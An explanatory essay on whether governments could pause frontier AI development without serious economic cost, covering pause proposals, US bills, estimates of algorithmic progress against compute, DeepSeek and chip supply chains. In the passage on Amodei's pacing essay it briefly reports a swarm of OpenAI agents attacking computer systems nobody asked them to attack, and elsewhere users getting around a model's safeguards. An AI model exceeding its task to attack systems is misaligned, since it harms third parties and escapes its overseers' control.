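# Can governments pause AI development without serious economic cost?

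## What does it mean to say that AI cannot be paused cheaply?

An AI pause is a rule that stops the development of AI models more capable than today's for a set time, while existing models may stay in use. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when more than 1,000 executives and scientists signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Objections soon followed, including R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, which warned that a halt would delay medical and energy research and weaken democracies in their competition with China. No government imposed the pause. The idea and the objections to it returned to Washington in 2026, with bills in Congress and the heads of several leading AI companies asking for slower progress.

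Opponents of a pause claim that AI is not a discretionary technology. A technology is discretionary if a government can forgo or delay it at small cost to the country as a whole. A rule that wipes out one company's profits for a year may cost the country little, but a rule that lowers growth for a decade does not. Opponents often conflate three questions: whether a government can pause AI, what the pause would cost, and whether it would slow development worldwide or only in that country. The answers can differ, since a government might be able to stop its own companies without affecting development elsewhere.

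A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model by repeatedly adjusting those numbers. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot a question. Both need compute, which means either the chips and data centers used for AI or the amount of calculation they perform. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once copies are in circulation, neither the developer nor a government can recall them all.

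A pause in the strict sense stops training but lets inference continue. Pacing, a milder measure, means continuing to develop frontier AI but deliberately more slowly than is possible.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that AI cannot be paused cheaply comes apart into four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Progress in AI comes from knowledge that no state controls. It would count against this if the best models depended on things a government can find and count, such as advanced chips, and if developers who knew the published methods but lacked the chips kept producing weaker models.
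2. Work that one country blocks moves elsewhere instead of stopping. Evidence against this would be earlier restrictions after which researchers stayed where they were and the total amount of work fell, or a shortage abroad of the chips, electricity and money that the displaced work would need.
3. Pausing is itself expensive. This looks weaker if most of the economic gain of the next few years comes from adoption, the spread of existing AI through firms and households, because a pause leaves adoption free to continue.
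4. Falling behind is expensive. This fails if a country that had stopped could draw level again within months, or if countries that buy a technology gain almost as much from it as the country that invents it.

The claim does not depend on all four. If pausing is expensive in itself, it is expensive whatever other countries do. But work moving abroad harms a country only if falling behind is expensive. Otherwise, the country can let others do the research and buy the results.

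The claim also combines two arguments that are in tension. One is that AI advances through freely available mathematics, which no state can contain, and the other is that the race to develop it is decisive. If the knowledge spreads freely, a country that paused could learn what others had found and resume from there. A delay would do lasting damage only if the leader kept an advantage that spreads less easily, such as chips, customers, or AI systems that speed up their own improvement. Anyone who makes both arguments needs to explain what that advantage is.

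### Who makes the claim, and who rejects it

The best-known argument that governments cannot control knowledge of AI comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, including OpenAI. In May 2024, he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior Biden White House staff. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reproduces the account he gave the New York Times in January 2025. He said officials told them that two or three large companies would build AI under direct government control. Andreessen objected that the government could not ban open-source AI "because it's just math and code on the internet." By his account, the officials answered that the United States had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same for math or AI.

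This is one side's memory of a private meeting, and the wording has changed over time. In a July report by Fortune (2024), the investors presented as verbatim a reply in which the officials added that the classified physics research "vanished". If the officials did say that, they were rejecting the first premise outright by claiming that a state can control knowledge and has done so before.

Andreessen also wrote in March 2024, "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips," as Hays (2024) reported in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*. By including chips, he concedes part of his point, because chips, unlike knowledge, are physical objects that factories make and customs officers can stop.

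The chief executive in that headline is Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic develops the Claude models. Speaking in San Francisco in November 2024, Amodei mocked the phrase "just math". "Isn't your brain just math?" he asked, and went on, "The whole universe is math." Andreessen had used the phrase both to dismiss the dangers of AI and to deny that governments could control it. Amodei's reply is a good answer on the dangers, since a thing made of mathematics can plainly do harm, but it doesn't address whether governments can control AI.

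Anthropic's argument about control rests on hardware. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, arguing for tighter export rules, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). In a paper on the year 2028, Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Anthropic benefits when Chinese competitors lack chips, so its claims alone should not be treated as sufficient evidence.

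Yet Amodei (2026) also opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. One can therefore reject the argument from free-flowing mathematics and still hold that a pause would sacrifice too much. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the first reason seems to apply only if America stops and China does not, and asks Amodei whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. Amodei had partly answered in February 2026, when he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, though slowing down falls short of pausing (quoted in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez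 Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

President Trump argues mostly that the United States is in a race with China. On September 14, 2026, after Amodei and other company heads had called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that strong regulation would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Eight days later he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). By superintelligence he probably meant AI in general, because he announced in the same speech that American government documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*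 quotes him as saying of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

A large lead is an awkward premise for this conclusion. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) explains that Amodei treats the American lead as the limit on how far companies in democratic countries can slow down. On that reasoning, a bigger lead leaves more room to slow down.

On NBC's *Meet the Press* on September 13, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress cannot rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's paraphrase. That is a point about lawmaking and does not commit him to any of the four premises, though people sometimes attribute more to the Republican leadership. Commentators have made the fuller argument. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders' War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) argued that other countries would not stop just because America did, and that Americans could then spend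 decades trying to catch up.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for a global moratorium, thinks governments have the means to stop AI but have lacked the will. Writing in Townhall in 2026, he cited the Trump administration's decision to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models after it learned that users could get around the safeguards on the company's Fable 5 model. Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, altogether. The case shows that a government can take a leading company's finished product off the market, but stopping training at many companies in several countries is a larger task. To do that, Krueger proposes getting rid of the compute that powers frontier AI, which he thinks would also address the worry that nobody could verify an agreement with China. He bases his argument on the danger of AI and doesn't estimate what removing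 the compute would cost.

Krueger, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the campaign group PauseAI all want a pause that binds the major powers together, not one by the United States alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, quotes all three. The dialogue's supporter of a pause complains that almost nobody wants a unilateral one, and adds that inference could continue in both countries while training slowed. This seems a fair description of the campaigners, but it fits Congress less well. The superintelligence bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would require a pause at home, but would require the government only to seek agreements abroad. Roll Call reports that Casar has acknowledged that some people object to a mandatory domestic pause for this reason. The cost of pausing alone therefore still matters, even if most campaigners would prefer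 a joint pause.

### Five measures that go by the name of a pause

Politicians, campaigners and journalists use "pause" for at least five different measures. The cost of each would depend a good deal on what it allows to continue.

| Measure | What has to stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a compute threshold | The largest training runs | Smaller runs, most research, inference |
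| Cap on research compute | Large experiments with new methods | Inference, and perhaps training by known methods |
| Wait before release | Use of a new model until the wait ends | Use of older models, and usually further training |
| Ban on new data centers | Growth in domestic compute | Training and inference in existing buildings |
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems above a defined level of ability | Work on systems below that level |

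The 2023 letter came close to setting a training threshold when it asked companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes this passage among its findings. But the letter's threshold was based on a model's ability, which nobody can measure before training. Compute is easier to regulate because a developer has to plan it in advance. A 2024 model bill, which *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* discusses, sorted AI systems by the amount of calculation in their final training run. The first threshold, between low and medium concern, was 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, which the draft treats as a starting value. These tiers only classify systems, so legislators would still have to attach a ban to one.

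A cap on research compute would limit the experiments companies use to find better methods. It is the least developed of the five ideas. Krueger's plan is the closest proposal, but removing the chips would end large-scale inference as well as research, which is more than a pause as defined above.

Waiting periods have the strongest support inside the industry. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he turned from individual models to the speed of the whole field, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had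 attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. The essay proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then coordinated limits among companies in democratic countries, then whatever coordination is possible with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By his own account this is not a pause, since pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

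The November essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The most concrete is the speed limit, which would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The wait would apply to internal research. Public release would depend on independent tests, and the government could block a model that failed them. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the research wait, with an exemption for safety work, and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

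Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in Congress in July 2026. According to WLRN's summary, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would allow the government to pause one company without pausing the whole industry.

Sanders introduced the data center bill, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centers. The bill defines these as sites that develop or run AI models at scale, or that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal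 approval of AI products before release, sharing the economic gains with workers, and protecting electricity bills, the climate and local communities. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

S. 4214 would still let developers train stronger models in existing data centers, but it would hold back the capacity that ordinary users need for inference. It may therefore slow adoption more directly than frontier development. To address the objection that work would move abroad, the bill would require the commerce secretary to prohibit exports of chips and computers for AI data centers, or for large-scale training and deployment, to any country without comparable laws. Whether the export ban would work depends on who controls the chips.

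Sanders and Casar introduced their other bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23, 2026. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI development, which would last until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The definition of superintelligence has varied. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The press release, which Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity.

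The bill's reach depends even more on a second list, of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and that is surely right for most products. But if the sponsors describe current frontier models correctly, the bill would take those models out of use, which would cost far more than stopping only new training.

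Neither Sanders bill had become law by early December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the superintelligence bill was unlikely from the start to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested that the next Congress take up a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican votes.

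## Does AI advance through published mathematics or through scarce computing power?

AI advances through both, and the two multiply. Researchers summarize this in an accounting identity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times less compute a method needs than an older reference method to reach the same capability. Effective compute is the product of the two, so a developer who uses 10 times as many operations and a method three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is called algorithmic progress. The term is loose because it also covers gains from better training data, as the researcher Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

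The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about 5 times a year, and efficiency 2 to 6 times. Effective compute is the product of the two, so each factor's share of the growth is calculated with logarithms. If compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, compute accounts for log 5 / log 15, or 59%, of the growth in effective compute. Its share falls to 41% if efficiency grows 10 times a year, and to 28% if efficiency grows 60 times. Researchers' estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from 3 to 60 times, so whether the first premise holds depends partly on which estimate is right.

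### How fast do the methods improve?

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the training compute, measured capability and release dates of past models. One approach is to fix a level of capability, find the least compute used to reach it at each date, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. Another is to fit an equation relating compute, capability and date to data from many models at once.

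The low figure comes from a statistical estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. The estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which tracked the minimum compute needed for a given capability from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Scher found a weighted average reduction of about 60 times a year and a median of 16.

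These two figures measure different things. Scher's is a rate for followers. Once somebody has built a model, others know it can be done and can train on its answers. The leader lacks this help, so efficiency at the frontier may improve more slowly. Post-training also matters a good deal. Epoch AI lists one estimate that the first reasoning models brought roughly a 10-fold gain on some tests.

The data are also thin. Scher's rate ranges from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level of capability. A critic in the comments argued that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still distrusted so wide a spread. Developers also increasingly train models to do well on the tests themselves, which inflates any estimate based on test scores.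 The 3-fold figure is uncertain too, because it relies on the assumption that all developers are equally efficient at a given date. Epoch AI reports an argument that correcting this could lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Other estimates fall in between, or match the low one for different reasons. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, gives 6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of using open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. That figure measures savings in inference, so its agreement with the 2024 figure for training is weaker confirmation than it appears. Ho's own best guess is now 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Scher's is 20, with a range from 2 to 200. A government should plan for the range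 and not rely heavily on any single number.

Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today. The table shows what a model of the same capability would need in two years. To convert operations into chip-hours and dollars, it assumes 10^18 operations per chip-hour and $2 per chip-hour, roughly the values implied by the figures for DeepSeek's V3 in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025).

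| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Chip-hours | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 100 million | $200 million |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 (9 times fewer) | 11 million | $22 million |
| 10 times | 10^24 (100 times fewer) | 1 million | $2 million |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 (3,600 times fewer) | 28,000 | $56,000 |

At the low rate, a regulator who had banned runs above 10^26 operations would have to lower the threshold to about 10^25. A run of that size would still occupy 10,000 chips for more than six weeks, so a government might notice it. At the high rate, one machine with eight chips could train an equally capable model in five months, and a compute threshold would be close to useless on its own. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors keeping the option of a halt open, accepts this problem. In *The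 Closing Window* (2026), he concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to limit some research as well.

The high rate applies only to capabilities that somebody has already reached, whereas a pause is meant to stop new ones. If every major developer stopped, nobody would have a stronger model to copy, so the slower frontier rate would better predict how long a threshold lasted. If only one country stopped, developers elsewhere would keep producing stronger models, and the cost of matching them would fall at roughly the high rate.

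### What made the best models better

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, approached the question from the other side and asked how much of each model's performance its compute explains. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

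ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, C is its training compute, δ is the gain that all developers share in a given period, ν is a particular company's lasting advantage, and ε is whatever is peculiar to the model. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. Between those periods, the training compute of the top models grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared progress in methods contributed a factor of 7.5.

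Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the minimum compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. A compute limit would therefore restrict new records most and low-compute versions of existing abilities least, which is roughly what the designers of a pause would want.

The sample ends in March 2025, however, and the relationship may have changed since. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its early 2026 analysis without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation. The method also has trouble separating the effect of compute from that of talent and data, because a company that can afford the largest training run can usually afford the best engineers and data too. Including a fixed effect for each company only partly corrects for this.

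### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The identity separates compute from efficiency, but for some of the most important methods, the efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute. A scale-independent method saves the same proportion of compute in runs of any size, while a scale-dependent method saves a larger proportion as runs grow and may save nothing in small ones. Researchers express both kinds of saving as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 5 if a new method matches the old one with a fifth of the compute.

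*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorted seven well-known methods by whether their benefits depend on scale. The largest gain, 20 to 50 times, came from the transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models and processes all the words of a passage in parallel. The paper classed it as scale-dependent. Rotary embeddings, a better way of encoding each word's position, helped at every scale, but only by a factor of 1.7.

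They then trained two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two methods that they had classed as scale-dependent made the smaller model worse, with gains of 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 is break-even, and came close to breaking even in the larger one. Three scale-independent methods together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger, so even these lost some of their value as size increased. The larger model is little more than twice the size of the smaller, so this is a weak test of what happens at the frontier.

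*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured the difference in compute. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total reduction by a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements achieved a factor of 7.9.

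They next trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage widened as the models grew. Extended to the compute of 2023, the trend implies a gain of 352 times from the switch to transformers and 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain of 3,360 times. The rest, a factor of about 2.6, comes from smaller improvements that mostly don't depend on scale. A developer with very little compute, around 10^16 operations, might have gained only a factor of 20 from the same decade of discoveries.

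Those large numbers come from extrapolating a trend in tiny models across several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope changes them a lot, though the direction seems more secure. The same work also shows that estimates of yearly progress are unreliable because they depend on the baseline. A series of increasingly large modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer.

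Better data may be the main exception. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold, and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The old and new methods ran at the same small scale, up to 10^19 operations, so the data gains were available to people with few chips. But those gains may be smaller in large models, which can train on mediocre text without much harm. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the recipes, because many of the improvements in them made it possible to use huge amounts of compute at all.

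Scale dependence strengthens the case for using compute limits to pause AI development. A cap on training would keep developers from using more chips and from getting the full benefit of methods they already know. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Algorithmic progress would not stop, because data and scale-independent methods would keep improving.

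### How much compute does it take to find a new method?

A pause would last longer if researchers also needed many chips to make discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the papers that introduced them. Half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or on eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. The transformer paper reports using one machine with eight older chips.

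Barnett wants governments to be able to restrain AI, but he concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His conclusion is the best evidence for the first premise.

Counting published advances probably understates the compute involved, because papers leave out most failures and the count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows how much may be missing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about 10% of that went to the final training of models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released.

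Testing new ideas takes a lot of compute because small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An academic with eight chips can find a promising method but can't establish that it will work in a model a million times larger. The compute needed is also rising. Barnett found that, among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. A cap on research compute would therefore slow discovery more in future than it would have in the past, but to do so it would have to be set far below the compute used in a frontier training run.

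### What is public and what is secret

Andreessen's phrase "math and code on the internet" describes AI's foundations well. Anyone can read the transformer paper and the research on how performance rises with compute. The recipes Patel and Han used and the collections of text are also public. Meta and DeepSeek have released the weights of strong models, along with long accounts of how they trained them.

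However, nobody can tell from a model's weights which data it was trained on, in what order, or what the developer tried first. The leading closed companies publish little of this. Epoch AI often has to estimate how much compute their models used, and has too little public information to work out how fast post-training improves.

AI companies' largest secret is probably their data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Meta's older Llama 2, trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with the Chinese model Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and test questions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practice tasks. Some of this advantage is temporary. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the same data and environments to other companies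 months later, at a much lower price.

Failed experiments are also valuable, because a company that knows which approaches fail can avoid paying to explore them. Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the value of all such private knowledge, and they attribute 14 to 18% of the differences in performance to the company that built the model. Some companies used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did. But two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so even a company with this knowledge does not get the same result from it every time. Specialization explains some of that spread.

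### DeepSeek as a test of ideas against chips

People who argue that AI advances through ingenuity most often cite DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Chinese company, then little known, drew worldwide attention with models close to the best American ones and a claimed training cost of about $6 million. According to 80,000 Hours, Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

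DeepSeek did save compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 11 times as long, 30.8 million chip-hours, on better chips and performed no better, according to Sanderson and colleagues. But this comparison favors DeepSeek, because many researchers think Meta used more compute to make up for inefficient methods. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, well behind several American companies.

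DeepSeek's V3 also followed the usual relation between compute and model size. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predict 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of its design, close to what the company reported. The $6 million covers only the final training run. If that run took the same share of research spending as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole effort would have cost between $25 million and $58 million, which is still cheap.

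DeepSeek's later models are more informative, because the company says what held them back. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports reasoning scores comparable with those of GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and a high-compute version reached gold-medal level in the international mathematics and informatics olympiads. But the model's knowledge of the world lagged behind that of the leading closed models, which the company blames on "fewer total training FLOPs" and proposes to fix with more compute. The model also had to write longer chains of reasoning to match Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, so inference used up part of the compute that DeepSeek had saved in training.

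*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims that the model has the best general knowledge of any open model, though it trails Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that it matches closed models on many reasoning tests. Trivium China (2026) judged that it clearly lagged behind the leading American models. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, insiders told a Chinese outlet that DeepSeek had postponed work on images and other media because it lacked compute and cash. The company also admitted that it lacked the chips to offer the larger version to most customers, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes.

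So the evidence mostly counts against the first premise in its strong form. DeepSeek knew the published methods and invented good ones of its own, but a shortage of chips still left its models somewhat weaker, by months rather than a generation. The test is imperfect because DeepSeek had American chips, and U.S. officials say it trained V4 on smuggled ones. It could also learn from stronger American models, including by training on their answers. Nobody has yet seen what an equally able company would do without American chips or stronger American models to learn from.

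Scarce computing power might make a company more inventive. Trivium China thinks DeepSeek's published work shows other Chinese developers how to work with less compute and with Chinese chips. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying methods or training on a competitor's answers mainly helps a company catch up. To take the lead, it would have to improve its own methods faster than companies that can run far more experiments.

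### When AI does the research

All of these estimates describe a period when people did nearly all the research. That is changing. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) identifies 2026 as the year when AI began to speed up its own development. If AI systems can do researchers' work, efficiency might rise quickly even while the number of chips stays fixed.

Economists and forecasters use one number, r, to describe whether AI progress could accelerate without more chips. Doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and gradually slows if r is below 1. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1, and Ho argues that they contain two errors. Most assume that efficiency triples each year, but the true figure may be closer to tenfold, and correcting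 this raises r. They also credit researchers with gains that came from using larger computers, and correcting that lowers r. Ho leans toward thinking that limited computing power would hold back this kind of acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

How much automated research could speed up AI progress depends largely on whether the next gains come from data or from methods that depend on scale. An automated researcher can repeatedly test new ways of filtering text on a small model, and Patel and Han think this kind of progress could speed up a lot. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also expects data shortages to slow such an acceleration but not stop it. Even a very capable AI system would still have to wait for a huge computer to test an idea that shows its value only in a huge model.

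Automated research would also weaken a pause, because companies could still run their existing models. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A company forbidden to train a successor could have copies of its existing model look for better methods, then use those methods when the pause ended. However, automated researchers need chips to work, so a cap on research compute would restrain them more than it would restrain people, provided it counted the inference that companies use for research.

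## Who controls the computing power, and can a government restrict its use?

A limit on computing power works only if a government can find the chips and has authority over the companies that make or own them. AI chips are easier to control than most goods because a few companies dominate each stage of production.

### From lithography machines to data centers

The chip supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds machines that use it. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, according to the economist Barry Eichengreen and two co-authors in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. It costs about $400 million, according to *AI breakout time*,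 so a secret purchase is unlikely. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019, 80,000 Hours reports. China makes decent chips with older machines, but it doesn't make the best chips.

Taiwan's TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for making the 3- and 5-nanometer processors in current AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. TSMC also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. This memory, a very fast type called high-bandwidth memory, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Spending on AI chip components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that memory's share rose from 52% to 63%. US rules have barred sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that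 Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

The four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, are all American. Epoch AI found that in 2025 they used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. A government that wanted fewer AI chips could therefore limit packaging and memory without restricting most processors for phones and laptops.

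### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Researchers count AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

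OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. Together the five used roughly 30% of the world's AI compute. To limit frontier training, the US government would have to deal with these five developers and the few companies that rent chips to them.

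These figures are based on where companies are headquartered, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track where the chips are. American companies often build data centers abroad. MeriTalk, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the United States hosts 5,427 data centers, more than 10 times as many as any other country. But that total counts a small server hall the same as a site with 100,000 AI chips.

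### Why estimates of the American advantage range from 3.5 to 50

People debating a pause quote very different ratios of American to Chinese compute because they count different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives two ratios, and 80,000 Hours gives another two.

| US to China | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours | New AI compute that each country produces |
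| 16 to 1 | 80,000 Hours | Described as the compute of the two countries, but probably that of their leading labs |
| 14 to 1 | Calculated from Epoch AI | Chips owned by the five largest American owners and by all Chinese companies |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack | AI compute of the two countries |
| 3.5 to 1 | Parrack | Compute of one leading American lab and one Chinese counterpart |

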